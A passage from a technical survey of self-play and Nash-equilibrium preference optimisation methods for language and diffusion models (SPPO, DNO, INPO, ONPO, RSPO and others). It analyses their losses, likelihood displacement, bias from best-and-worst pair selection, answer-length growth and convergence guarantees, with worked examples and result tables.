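|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.108 |
| B minus C | 0.6 | −0.30 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.108 |
| C minus A | 0.4 | −0.14 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.108 |

The gradient is zero even though no pair has reached its own target. Comparisons with B push A up, and comparisons with C push it down by the same amount. The pushes on B and C cancel in the same way. Because the loss is a convex function of the gaps, this point is its minimum.

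Going from π_t to the target update lowers the loss with exact win rates from 0.0728 to zero, and lowers the single-verdict loss by the same amount, from 1 to 0.9272. Because about 93% of the single-verdict loss remains even after a perfect fit, the training loss is a poor measure of how close the network is to its target.

### The algorithm as run

Zhang and colleagues ran three rounds on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had already learned to follow instructions. Each round has four steps:

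1. Take a new set of prompts and sample eight responses to each from π_t.
2. Choose the best and the worst, using the knockout tournament described earlier or, when the oracle is a reward model, the highest and lowest scores.
3. Compute the log-probabilities of both responses under π_ref and π_t.
4. Train on the squared loss, and use the result as π_{t+1}.

The algorithm outputs the last policy. A search over five values from 0.002 to 0.1 gave η = 0.005, and τ was set to a third of η. With these settings, every winner has a target lead of 100.

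Step 2 departs from the derivation because the best and worst of eight responses are not independent draws. In practice, the size of η leads to a second departure. At this setting, a win-rate difference of 0.22 would require h to reach 44, which multiplies the odds by about 10^19. The peak learning rate was only 5×10^(−7), as in SPPO's experiments, so training probably stopped far short of such targets.

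The anchors have little influence while h stays small, because the push on a pair is proportional to 100 − h. If earlier rounds have widened the winner's lead by 15 relative to the reference model, h starts the round at 5, and the reference anchor weakens the push by only 5%. Consistent with this, setting τ to zero in an ablation lowered the AlpacaEval 2.0 score by 1.0 point and the Arena-Hard score by 1.3 when the oracle was a preference model. Zhang and colleagues call this a clear margin. Scores fell on all three of their benchmarks with both oracles, but differences this small on 805 and 500 prompts are weak evidence on their own.

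### Limiting cases and neighbouring methods

When τ = 0, the reference model disappears from the loss, and INPO's target is the ordinary update for the game without a penalty. The loss is then REBEL's regression onto win rates, with one verdict per pair in place of the win-rate difference.

At τ = η the power on π_t is zero, and the current-policy anchor vanishes. The loss becomes the IPO loss with samples from π_t, and solving it fully gives the best reply, including the jumps from A to C to B. (If τ exceeded η, the power on π_t would be negative, and the update would push away from the current policy.)

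INPO and online IPO are closer than their formulas suggest. At the start of a round π equals π_t, so

h(π_t, y_w, y_l) − 1/(2η) = (τ/η)·( log[π_t(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − log[π_t(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] − 1/(2τ) ).

IPO squares the bracketed quantity on the right, so INPO's first gradient step on a batch is an online IPO step scaled by τ/η. Online IPO then draws new responses, while INPO solves a regression on the same batch, with the π_t term determining how far the policy should move based on these samples. Zhang and colleagues object that online IPO relies on policy-gradient training, which leaves it unclear how effectively the method minimises its objective. INPO alternates between sampling and training, which is easier to organise, but at η = 0.005 the regression may be no nearer to its minimum.

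Unlike SPPO, INPO needs neither a value for log Z_t nor a win rate for each response. It uses the same information as DNO-Prct, a winner and a loser, but has a finite target. However, it allows less freedom in choosing samples, because the single-verdict loss requires both responses to come from π_t.

This restriction can greatly increase the number of samples INPO needs. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* constructs a game in which INPO rarely samples the responses that would expose its policy's weaknesses. Unless the total number of samples is of order e^(1/(4τ)), the duality gap very probably stays above a fixed constant in every round. That number is about 150 at τ = 0.05 and about 10^65 at the τ used in INPO's experiments. The game is a worst case built for the proof, and a pretrained model may assign reasonable probability to useful responses from the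 start.

The proposed remedy, ENPO, pairs a response from an earlier policy with one from an *explorer* policy, chosen to reveal poorly covered parts of the game. The single-verdict identity no longer applies because the two responses are not both drawn from π_t. ENPO therefore goes back to estimating each response's win rate against the current policy, a step INPO was designed to avoid.

### Anticipating the next opponent

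INPO's update reacts to the opponent of the round that has just ended. In a cyclic game this reaction comes too late, which is why plain updates circle. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, add a forecast. Their method, ONPO (Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization), predicts that the next round's win rates will equal the latest ones. It maintains an auxiliary policy π' alongside the policy that writes the responses:

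π'_{t+1}(y) ∝ π'_t(y)·exp(w_t(y)/η)

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π'_{t+1}(y)·exp(w_t(y)/η).

(Their η is the reciprocal of the one here.) The first line records the win rates just observed, and the second acts on the forecast. Eliminating π' shows that, from the second round on,

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)·exp( [2w_t(y) − w_{t−1}(y)]/η ).

The update therefore extends the latest change in each win rate one round forward.

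With η = 1, the first round of ONPO gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.577, 0.223 and 0.201, the same policy as in the worked example. Against this policy, A wins 54.9% of the time and C wins 54.8%, so an ordinary update would leave the ratio between their probabilities almost unchanged. But A's win rate has fallen from 58% and C's has risen from 51%. ONPO extrapolates these changes to win rates of 51.8% for A and 58.7% for C, so C starts to gain on A immediately. The Nash Mirror Descent algorithm of Hosseini and colleagues uses the same two-step rule.

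For a language model, ONPO minimises two squared losses per round, each of the form

( log[π(y_w)/π'(y_w)] − log[π(y_l)/π'(y_l)] − 1/(2η) )².

The first loss uses π'_t as the anchor and produces π'_{t+1}, which the second loss uses as its anchor to produce π_{t+1}. Both lines of the update contain win rates against π_t, so both losses can use the same batch of pairs from π_t. The forecast requires no additional responses or verdicts, but it doubles the training. The main runs used η = 0.01, which gives a target lead of 50, with five rounds for the Llama 3 model and three for Mistral.

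ONPO has no reference anchor. The proof of its faster convergence cancels the change in win rates against the change in the policy, and a reference penalty would add a log-ratio term that does not cancel. Zhang and colleagues also argue that the anchor is unnecessary because small steps keep the policy close to earlier ones. This argument is less convincing than the proof because small steps add up, as the GVPO++ analysis showed for a fixed reward.

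### Several opponents, or several anchors

*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* generalises the game to n players, out of concern that training against one opponent at a time leads to oscillation and overfitting. In its update, the geometric mean of the other players' policies replaces π_t, and the average win rate against those players replaces w_t. However, if all the players start from the same model and use the same oracle, symmetry keeps them identical. The geometric mean is then the current policy, and the update reduces to the ordinary target update.

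The practical version, TD-MNPO, differs because it uses the model's own past policies as the other players. It replaces h with

log[π(y_w)/π(y_l)] − Σ_j λ_j·log[π_{t−j}(y_w)/π_{t−j}(y_l)],

where λ_j is the weight on the policy from j rounds earlier. With the squared loss and a target of 1/(2η), INPO is the case that gives π_t a weight of 1 − τ/η and π_ref a weight of τ/η. (The printed formulas are inconsistent here. The update multiplies the win rate by η, which implies a target of η/2, but the loss has 1/(2η).) The weights may also add up to less than one. The missing weight then acts as an anchor to a uniform distribution over texts, which flattens the policy.

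The older policies in TD-MNPO act more as anchors than as opponents. Both responses in a pair are sampled from the current policy, so the loss recovers win rates against only that policy, by the single-verdict identity. The published proof of equivalence also uses only those win rates. To measure an average win rate against past policies, the oracle would have to compare new responses with responses sampled from those policies.

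An ablation on Google's Gemma-2-9B suggests that using more than two anchors adds little. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 53.3% with no past policies in the loss, 54.3% with one, 57.3% with two and 57.4% with three.

A second version, HT-MNPO, does train several different players. Each player uses its own reward model as an oracle to label pairs of its own responses, and the other players' policies serve as anchors in its loss. This lets the players learn from reward models with conflicting preferences and keeps their policies from becoming identical. But the game is no longer zero-sum, so the usual convergence argument fails, and the paper offers no guarantee for this version.

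### Images, where the probability itself is missing

INPO needs the probability of each complete response. A language model computes it by multiplying token probabilities, but a diffusion model can't compute it this directly. A diffusion model starts from random noise x_T and removes a little noise at each of T steps until it reaches an image x_0. Many sequences of intermediate images can lead to the same x_0, so its probability is an integral over all of them.

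*Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) works with the whole denoising trajectory instead. Its probability is a product of single-step probabilities, which the model does define. The KL divergence between two distributions over trajectories is at least as large as the divergence between the corresponding distributions over final images, so penalising the first also limits how far the images can move. The oracle still judges only the final images, so the win rates do not change, and mirror descent gives the same update as before, with trajectories in place of responses.

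The trajectory version of h is a sum over all T steps, which would be slow to compute for every pair. Their method, Diff.-NPO, makes three further approximations:

1. It adds fresh noise to the finished images instead of storing the path that produced them.
2. It picks one random step t and scales its contribution up to stand for the whole sum.
3. It moves an average outside the logarithm of the loss, which by Jensen's inequality gives an upper bound on the loss it set out to minimise.

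Each single-step log-ratio then becomes a difference between squared errors. Let δ_θ be the model's error in predicting the noise added to the rejected image, minus its error on the preferred image. With δ_ref and δ_prev defined in the same way for the reference model and the previous policy, the loss is

−log σ( κ_t·[δ_θ − (τ/η)·δ_ref − (1 − τ/η)·δ_prev] ),

where κ_t is a positive weight that depends on the noise level. Training makes the model better at denoising the preferred image relative to the rejected one, beyond what the two anchors already achieve.

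Hu and colleagues replace INPO's squared loss with a sigmoid loss. They generate eight images per prompt, rank them by their average rank under five scoring models, and train on the best and worst. They point out that pairs chosen this way violate the single-verdict loss's assumption that verdicts are random and samples are drawn independently. With the squared loss instead of the sigmoid, the win rate against the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 60.3% to 54.8% on CLIP, a score for how well an image matches its prompt.

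The objection is sound, but switching to the logistic loss does not make the derivation valid. Even with independent pairs, the minimum of that loss is not at the difference in win rates, as with online DPO. The experiment also changed the loss but not how pairs were chosen, so it cannot show that the choice of pairs caused the drop. INPO itself trained on the best and worst of eight responses with a squared loss.

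Diff.-NPO also includes the most detailed test of how to divide the weight between the anchors. At τ/η = 1, it is an online version of DPO for diffusion models, with no anchor to the previous policy. The table shows average scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on test prompts from the Pick-a-Pic dataset.

| τ/η | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.26 | 0.686 | 5.750 |
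| 8/9 | 21.40 | 0.800 | 5.785 |
| 1/2 | 21.48 | 0.890 | 5.877 |
| 1/3 | 21.34 | 0.782 | 5.792 |
| 1/9 | 21.29 | 0.810 | 5.904 |

An even split did best overall, ahead of both extremes, although the aesthetic score was highest at 1/9. These scores came from the same models that ranked the training images, so the table shows which split best optimises for the oracle, but not whether the reference anchor prevents the model from exploiting the oracle's mistakes.

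## What pairwise losses and selected pairs leave uncontrolled

INPO's loss, like those of REBEL, DNO and online IPO, depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so adding the same number to both leaves it unchanged. When the pairs cover every response, such a shift is impossible because the probabilities must sum to one. But a training round samples only a few responses to each prompt, so their log-ratios can shift down by almost any amount, with the lost probability moving to unsampled responses.

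Suppose training in the worked example uses only A and B. At η = 0.5, the target update gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.577, 0.223 and 0.201. A policy with probabilities of 0.05, 0.019 and 0.931 has the same ratio of A to B, up to rounding, and so the same loss, although it nearly always writes C. *RSPO* describes the losses of DNO and INPO as necessary but not sufficient for the exact update. This is true when training samples only a few pairs, but not when the pairs cover all responses.

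### When the preferred response loses probability

Let a and b be the gradients of the winner's and the loser's log-probabilities. A gradient step on a pairwise loss moves the parameters along a − b, which changes the winner's log-probability in proportion to a·a − a·b. If a·b is larger than a·a, both log-probabilities fall, and the loser's falls faster. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this gradient entanglement. It is most likely when the two responses are similar, because their gradients then point in similar directions.

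Wu and colleagues based their objection to pairwise losses on a 2024 finding by Pal and colleagues that DPO lowered the loser's probability but barely changed the winner's. In later experiments, the winner's probability often fell too. Razin, Malladi and colleagues named this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) and produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Their explanation is that training moves the model's internal state along the difference between the vectors for the two words. The part the vectors share cancels out, and the remainder can point towards a word with the opposite meaning. They saw similar results with IPO, and their theory also covers REBEL.

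Their safety experiment is closer to the game methods because the model wrote both responses in each pair. A judge preferred responses that refused unsafe prompts, and PairRM, the oracle in SPPO's experiments, broke ties. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. After DPO training, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, although refusing was the only behaviour the data rewarded.

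To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues sum the model's hidden embeddings over each response. They score each pair by the inner product of the two sums minus the squared length of the winner's sum, which is a·b − a·a with embeddings in place of gradients. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores (adjusted for response length) prevented the fall in refusals. Adding a supervised term that directly raises the winner's probability also prevented the fall, but it increased refusals less.

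*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs for 1,000 epochs, and the winners' average log-probability fell from −247 to −308 while the losers' fell from −259 to −437. This is far more training than any of the game methods use, but *DPO-Shift* (2025) also found displacement on held-out test data, so displacement is not confined to memorised pairs. According to *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), much of the fall comes from a few tokens whose probabilities drop sharply.

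The winners' probability can fall even when an update is correct. If pairs are independent draws from the current policy in the worked example, the exact update at η = 0.5 raises the winners' average log-probability by 0.019. At η = 0.1 it lowers the average by 0.16, because B and C sometimes win a comparison but still lose probability to A. Whether the fall is harmful depends on where the probability goes. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the probability goes to equally good responses, and suggest that it may often be benign in general instruction-following. It is less likely to be benign in mathematics, where few responses are correct, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO reduced mathematical and reasoning performance.

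Unlike a single round of DPO, the game methods sample from the updated policy in each new round, so the oracle can evaluate the texts that gained probability. This safeguard cannot correct anything within a round, which can contain hundreds of updates.

Researchers disagree about how much a supervised term can help. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a loss with such a term largely kept the winners' probability from falling, but the study did not test whether it would have fallen without the term. *ECHO* (2026) examines a more severe failure, in which the model's vocabulary collapses, and traces it to a shared offset that preference training adds to the final hidden state. A supervised term on the winner did not prevent the collapse.

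### Separate targets for the winner and the loser

SPPO gives each response its own target. For a pair with a certain verdict, Wu and colleagues write the loss in a form equivalent to

( s_w − 1/(2η) )² + ( s_l + 1/(2η) )²,

where s_w and s_l are the log-ratios of the winner and the loser. A shared shift now changes the loss, and its minimum has the winner above its old probability and the loser below.

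Whether this helps before training reaches the minimum depends on the step size. The winner gains probability whenever

a·b / a·a < ( 1/(2η) − s_w ) / ( 1/(2η) + s_l ).

*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* derives this condition for a version of the loss without a reference policy. At the start of a round, both log-ratios are zero, so the right side is 1 and the condition is the same as for a pairwise loss. SPPO's first step on such a pair can therefore lower the winner's probability as easily as a pairwise loss can. If both responses then become less likely, the right side rises above 1, which makes it easier for the winner's probability to recover but also for the loser's to rise.

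This correction is strong at η = 0.5, where the right side is 2 if the log-ratios s_w and s_l have fallen to −0.2 and −0.4. SPPO's experiments use 1/η = 1,000, and at that value log-ratios of −10 and −20 raise the right side only to 1.06. In short training runs, the separate targets therefore offer little more protection than a pairwise loss.

The constant matters more in these runs because it helps prevent displacement, not because it is accurate. With the exact log Z_t, early training would mostly push sampled responses down. SPPO's lower constant avoids this, acting much like the supervised term that others have added for the same purpose.

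Wu and colleagues credit the separate targets for SPPO's advantage over IPO. Benchmark scores can't confirm that explanation because they don't measure whether the winners' probabilities rose.

### Training on the best and worst of eight

INPO's single-verdict loss has the right minimum only if both responses are drawn independently from π_t, a condition that Zhang and colleagues call crucial. Their experiments instead used the best and worst of eight responses, following an earlier recipe for online RLHF.

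Suppose there are only two possible responses and the better one wins 60% of comparisons. Under independent sampling, 60% of the verdicts set a target lead of 1/(2η) for the better response and 40% set a lead of −1/(2η). The average is 0.1/η, which equals the difference in expected win rates divided by η. If selection always labels the better response as the winner, every target is 0.5/η. A response that wins 90% of comparisons would get the same target, although its correct lead is 0.4/η. Selection removes the comparisons that the better response loses, so the targets no longer reflect the size of the preference.

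With many responses, selection can also change which policy has the lower loss. Suppose the oracle follows a strict ranking, so a response's expected win rate is its percentile. The exact update changes each response's probability according to its percentile. A *two-level policy* instead multiplies the probability of every response above the median by one factor and every response below it by another, so the two groups' log-ratios differ by 1/(2η). The table gives the average single-verdict loss for both policies, multiplied by η².

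| Policy | Two independent draws | Best and worst of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Exact update | 0.083 | 0.094 |
| Two-level policy | 0.125 | 0.002 |

The exact update has a lower loss than the two-level policy when pairs are drawn independently, but a far higher loss when each pair is the best and worst of eight responses. This is because the selected responses fall on opposite sides of the median 99% of the time, and the two-level policy meets the target exactly for every such pair. However, it does not distinguish the best response from one just above the median.

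INPO's runs probably stop long before any such minimum. Early in training, selection has almost the opposite effect, because all pairs get the same push and the net push on a response depends on how much more often it is picked as the best than as the worst. With two independent draws, a response at the top of the ranking gets twice the push of one at the 75th percentile, as its win rate warrants. With the best and worst of eight draws, it gets 7.5 times the push of the one at the 75th percentile.

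Selection does less damage in REBEL and the theoretical version of DNO because each pair has its own target, based on the difference in rewards or expected win rates. If those values are accurate and the network can represent the target update, selection does not move the minimum. The same is true of SPPO with the exact log Z_t. If SPPO uses the constant 1/(2η) instead, the targets are generally inconsistent, so selection can move the minimum. Selection still affects which responses get the most training when a run stops early, and choosing responses by noisy win rates biases the targets. DNO-Prct lacks the advantage of pair-specific targets because it assigns every pair a target of 1.

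There are still good practical reasons to select pairs. Under a strict ranking, two random responses differ in expected win rate by 0.33 on average, while the best and worst of eight differ by 0.78, so each selected pair carries a stronger signal. Labels also become more reliable. If preferences follow a Bradley-Terry reward that is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single verdict is wrong about 24% of the time at the average gap between two random responses, but only about 5% of the time at the average gap between the best and worst of eight, provided the selection is accurate. Wide gaps may also reduce displacement by making it less likely that both responses are, for example, refusals.

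Selecting pairs also discards information. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against the usual filtering of difficult pairs and those that cause displacement, and proposes a training method that uses them. SPPO's loss can train on all five responses, but Wu and colleagues kept only two for a fair comparison with iterated DPO.

### Longer answers and RSPO's regularisers

None of these losses directly limits response length. If the oracle favours long answers, as Wu and colleagues suspect of PairRM, picking the best and worst of several responses amplifies the bias, because the winner is more often a long answer and the loser a short one.

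Displacement may add to this. Razin and colleagues found that the loser was often longer than the winner in the pairs most likely to cause displacement, while the winner was usually longer in the pairs least likely to cause it. A long winner would then tend to gain probability, and a short winner might lose it along with the loser. Nobody has tested whether this effect makes a model's answers longer.

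Separate targets don't prevent answers from getting longer. Over three rounds, SPPO increased Mistral-7B-Instruct's average answer length from 1,676 to 2,163 characters. Wu and colleagues' iterated DPO run reached 2,189 and their iterated IPO run 2,760. When *RSPO* ran a replication of SPPO for nine rounds, the average length grew from 1,802 after the first round to 3,402 after the last. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 peaked at 29.2% in the third round and ended at 24.5%.

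*RSPO* attributes the decline to over-optimisation of PairRM and adds a penalty for leaving the reference model to SPPO's loss. It tests three penalties:

- The *reverse KL* divergence, KL(π‖π_ref), is the penalty used elsewhere in the game. *RSPO* estimates it from the squared log-ratio of each sampled response to the reference model. This pulls every response back separately, so it also resists a shared downward shift.
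- The *forward KL* divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), is large when the policy stops producing texts that the reference model often writes.
- The χ² divergence mainly penalises large increases in probability relative to the reference model.

The table gives third-round AlpacaEval 2.0 results, with lengths in characters where *RSPO* lists them.

| Model | Penalty and weight | Length-controlled win rate | Length |
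|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None (SPPO) | 28.53 | 2,163 |
| Mistral-7B | χ², 0.1 | 29.97 | – |
| Mistral-7B | Reverse KL, 0.5 | 34.21 | – |
| Mistral-7B | Forward KL, 0.01, and reverse KL, 0.5 | 32.24 | 2,411 |
| Mistral-7B | Forward KL, 0.1, and reverse KL, 0.5 | 35.44 | 2,286 |
| Llama-3-8B | None (SPPO) | 38.77 | 2,066 |
| Llama-3-8B | Forward KL, 0.1 | 36.64 | 1,948 |
| Llama-3-8B | Reverse KL, 0.5 | 43.66 | 2,504 |
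| Llama-3-8B | Forward and reverse KL | 41.84 | 2,465 |

Reverse KL accounts for most of the improvement, but it does not make answers shorter. On Llama-3-8B, it made answers 438 characters longer than SPPO's. Forward KL made that model's answers slightly shorter but lowered the win rate. Combining the two gave the best result on Mistral, though the answers were still longer than SPPO's. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, reverse KL improved the win rate by only 1.3 points and left the length almost unchanged. Reverse KL also made Mistral's answers more varied, reducing the average overlap between different answers to the same prompt from 0.758 to 0.691.

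The size of the gains is hard to explain from the formula. If the runs kept SPPO's value of 1/η = 1,000, a response with an estimated win rate of 0.9 has a target log-ratio of 400. Once its log-ratio to the reference model reaches 10, a reverse KL penalty with a weight of 0.5 pulls it down with only about 1% of the force pushing it up. *RSPO* also tuned the type and weight of the penalty for each model, and reducing the forward KL weight on Mistral gave a lower score than removing the term. Differences of two or three points may therefore reflect tuning or variation between runs.

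## Which convergence guarantees survive the approximations

The convergence proofs for these methods mostly assume exact updates, but training only fits each update to sampled responses. Whether a proof applies to a real run depends on how many exact updates it requires and how small errors in each update affect convergence.

### From low regret to a small duality gap

In self-play, the current policy wins exactly half the time against itself. The *regret* after T rounds is how much more the best single policy could have won against the same opponents:

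R_T = max over π of Σ_t [P(π ≻ π_t) − 1/2].

The even mixture π̄ picks one of π_1 to π_T uniformly at random to write each answer. A rival's win rate against π̄ is the average of its win rates against those policies, so the strongest rival beats π̄ with probability 1/2 + R_T/T. By symmetry, π̄ beats that rival with probability 1/2 − R_T/T. The duality gap is the difference between these probabilities, 2R_T/T, and it shrinks to zero whenever the regret R_T grows more slowly than T.

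*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* proves that the gap is at most 2R_T/T when there is a penalty for diverging from the reference model. The proof uses the fact that a mixture's KL divergence from the reference model never exceeds the average of its members' divergences.

The target update has low regret by the argument for repeated damped steps. For a rival policy π, let D be KL(π‖π_1), its divergence from the starting policy. The rival's average win rate then exceeds one half by at most

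1/(8η) + η·D/T.

Setting η to √(T/(8D)) minimizes the bound, giving √(D/(2T)). Wu and colleagues prove this 1/√T rate for SPPO with the exact log Z_t, and Zhang and colleagues prove it, with a penalty, for the average of INPO's policies. Rosset and colleagues take the same result for DNO from the analysis by Swamy and colleagues.

### How many rounds that takes

Suppose the rival always writes the same excellent text, to which the starting model assigns a probability of e^(−100), so D is 100. The table compares this rival with two milder ones. The first draws eight responses from the starting model and submits the best, so its D is about 1.2 if the oracle ranks responses strictly.

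| Rival's divergence D | Rounds until the bound falls to 100% | Rounds to limit the rival to 55% | Rounds to limit the rival to 52.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (best of eight) | 3 | 241 | 964 |
| 10 | 20 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| 100 | 200 | 20,000 | 80,000 |

If no rival has a larger D, limiting every rival to a 55% win rate means a duality gap of 0.1, and limiting them to 52.5% means a gap of 0.05. Published runs use three to six rounds. After six, the bound limits the best-of-eight rival to a win rate of about 82% and places no limit on the other two.

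Larger steps do not help. At η = 5, the best value for 20,000 rounds, no update multiplies a response's probability by more than about 1.1. Making the excellent text likely within three rounds would require η below about 0.015. The first term of the bound, 1/(8η), would then exceed 8, which is too large to limit a win rate.

These are worst-case bounds, so a short run may still produce a good policy, but the 1/√T theorems cannot explain why.

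### Beating the previous policy is not enough

The average of many policies is awkward to deploy, so training normally keeps a single policy. Rosset and colleagues offer a different assurance for this case. The target update maximises P(π ≻ π_t) − η·KL(π‖π_t). Leaving the policy unchanged scores exactly 1/2, so the maximiser scores at least that, and

P(π_{t+1} ≻ π_t) ≥ 1/2 + η·KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t).

Every exact step therefore beats the policy before it, by a margin one can estimate from samples. The true margin is η times the sum of the KL divergences between the two policies in both directions. In the worked example, the inequality guarantees a win rate of at least 50.8%, and the actual win rate is 51.7%.

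Rosset and colleagues describe this monotonic improvement as exclusive to batched training, because a single gradient step may not get close to the target. But a small enough exact gradient step on P(π ≻ π_t) also beats π_t, unless the gradient is zero.

When preferences follow a reward, the response with the highest reward has the highest win rate against every policy, so each exact step raises that response's probability.

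With cyclic preferences, a sequence of policies can keep beating its predecessors and never settle, just as C beats A, B beats C and A beats B. The worked example shows how badly this can go. Its Nash policy π* gives every response some probability, which is only possible if all three responses tie with π*. So P(π* ≻ π_t) is exactly 1/2 whatever the current policy is. Averaging the log-ratios of the target update over π* then gives

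KL(π*‖π_{t+1}) − KL(π*‖π_t) = log Z_t − 1/(2η).

The right side is the error in SPPO's constant, which is never negative and is zero only when all win rates are equal. Every exact step therefore produces a policy that beats the previous one but, by this measure, is further from the Nash policy. The first step raises the divergence from 0.153 to 0.170, although the duality gap falls. The gap rises on the next step, even though the third policy beats the second.

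### Guarantees for the latest policy

A penalty for leaving the reference model can stop the circling. For INPO's exact update, Zhang and colleagues prove that

KL(π*‖π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − τ/η)·KL(π*‖π_t) + 8C²/η²,

where π* is now the Nash policy of the penalised game. The penalty shrinks the distance by a fixed fraction, and the last term allows for overshooting. With a constant η, the bound never falls below 8C²/(η·τ). If η instead grows as τ(t + 2)/2, the fraction becomes t/(t + 2) and the overshoot shrinks like 1/t², which gives

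KL(π*‖π_T) ≤ 32C²/(τ²·(T + 1)).

The constant C is the larger of 1 and B·τ, where B bounds the log-ratio between the reference model and any policy that the algorithm reaches. Zhang and colleagues have to assume that B is finite. For exact updates with η at least τ, this assumption always holds. Win rates differ by at most 1, so the log-ratios never exceed 1/τ and C is 1.

This 1/T rate is for a KL divergence, so it is not directly comparable with the 1/√T rates for the duality gap. The bound also depends heavily on τ. It takes about 3,200 rounds to fall to 1 at τ = 0.1, and about 11.5 million at roughly τ = 0.0017, the value used in INPO's experiments. Those experiments also kept η fixed at 0.005, and with that setting the bound never falls below 960,000.

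*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) gets a faster convergence rate from magnetic mirror descent, an older method for solving games. The update pulls the current policy toward another policy, called the "magnet". If the magnet is the reference model, the exact update has the same form as INPO's. For this game, a constant η of at least τ + 1/(4τ) removes the overshoot term, so each round multiplies KL(π*‖π_t) by at most 1 − τ/η. This works because a policy always ties with itself, so most of the preference terms cancel, and the two KL penalties are large enough to absorb the rest.

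At τ = 0.1, η must be at least 2.6, and the divergence halves about every 18 rounds. At INPO's τ, η would have to be about 150, or 30,000 times the value used in the experiments, and the divergence would halve about every 62,000 rounds.

To reach the Nash policy of the game without a penalty, the method periodically replaces the magnet with the current policy. If training has solved the penalised game by then, the new magnet π_new is the best reply to itself under a penalty for leaving the old magnet π_old. For any Nash policy π° of the original game, it follows that

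KL(π°‖π_new) ≤ KL(π°‖π_old) − KL(π_new‖π_old).

Each replacement therefore brings the policy closer to equilibrium, which is the opposite of what the plain update did in the worked example.

*Extragradient Preference Optimization* also converges at a linear rate in the penalised game, so the error shrinks by a constant factor each round. Its second update is computed against a provisional policy instead of the old one, so η need not grow as τ shrinks. The number of rounds then grows like 1/τ, compared with 1/τ² for the magnetic update.

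For ONPO, the optimistic variant, Zhang and colleagues prove a faster rate only for the mixture of its policies, whose duality gap is of order 1/T. The published bound is 4√D/T, but for D above 1 the proof supports only 4D/T. With D = 100, guaranteeing a gap of 0.05 would still take 8,000 rounds, a tenth of the number for the plain update. The theorem also requires η to be at least 2, whereas the experiments used 0.01. ONPO outputs its latest policy rather than the mixture, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this policy may not converge because their game has no penalty.

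| Method | Policy that converges | Rate with exact updates | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Average | Gap of order 1/√T | Squared, one response at a time |
| DNO | Average | Gap of order 1/√T | Cross-entropy on pairs |
| INPO | Latest, with a penalty | KL of order 1/T | Squared, on pairs |
| ONPO | Average | Gap of order 1/T | Squared, on pairs, fitted twice |
| Magnetic update | Latest | Linear with a fixed magnet | INPO's squared loss can fit it |
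| Extragradient | Latest, with a penalty | Linear | Online IPO's squared loss, two updates per step |

Training with a simple regression loss can still have a convergence guarantee for the latest policy, but this requires either a penalty or a moving magnet, along with much smaller steps than anyone has used in practice.

### When each round only fits the target

Rosset and colleagues analyse a single round of the theoretical DNO, which uses soft targets. Let N be the number of training pairs and Π the set of policies that the network can represent, which they assume to be finite. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted policy satisfies

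average of TV(π_{t+1}, target)² ≤ constant · K_t · R² · log(|Π|/δ) / N.

The average is over prompts. TV is the *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same set of responses. R bounds the log-ratios, and K_t is a *coverage coefficient*.

The proof has four steps:

1. A standard result for cross-entropy limits the error in the predicted probabilities to order log(|Π|/δ)/N.
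2. Undoing the sigmoid turns this into an error in the differences between log-ratios. The slope of the sigmoid sets the cost of this step, which is why large rescaled targets weaken the bound.
3. Multiplying by K_t transfers the error from the training pairs to pairs with one response from the target and one from the fitted policy.
4. A small error in log-ratios on those pairs implies a small total variation.

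K_t is the mean squared error on the pairs in step 3 divided by the mean squared error on the training pairs. If both training responses come from π_t and the fitted policy is close to the target, K_t is at most about e^(1/η). This bound is 7.4 at η = 0.5, but about 10^58 at η = 0.0075, the value derived earlier from DNO's experimental coefficient. Rosset and colleagues expect the actual K_t to be far below the bound, because fine-tuning changes a language model's behaviour only modestly.

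The bound's other requirements are just as hard to meet at scale. If Π contains every setting of 7 billion 16-bit parameters, log|Π| is about 8×10^10, while DNO's largest rounds used about 100,000 prompts. Networks generalise far better than this count suggests, and Rosset and colleagues note that similar results could hold for infinite classes. As it stands, the bound is more useful for choosing samples than for deciding how many are needed.

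The theorem also assumes *realizability*, meaning that Π contains the exact target for any policy that training might produce. Without this assumption, no amount of data removes the error. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* relaxes the assumption slightly, requiring the target to be in Π only while the current policy is some distance from equilibrium. Without this relaxation, a finite class would need to contain an infinite sequence of ever closer targets.

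Rosset and colleagues expect the errors from each round simply to add to the guarantee for exact updates, but they do not prove this. Repeating the regret argument with fitted policies shows what would have to be small. Let e_t be the average of log[target(y)/π_{t+1}(y)] over the rival's responses. The rival's average win rate then exceeds one half by at most

1/(8η) + η·D/T + η·(average of e_t over the rounds).

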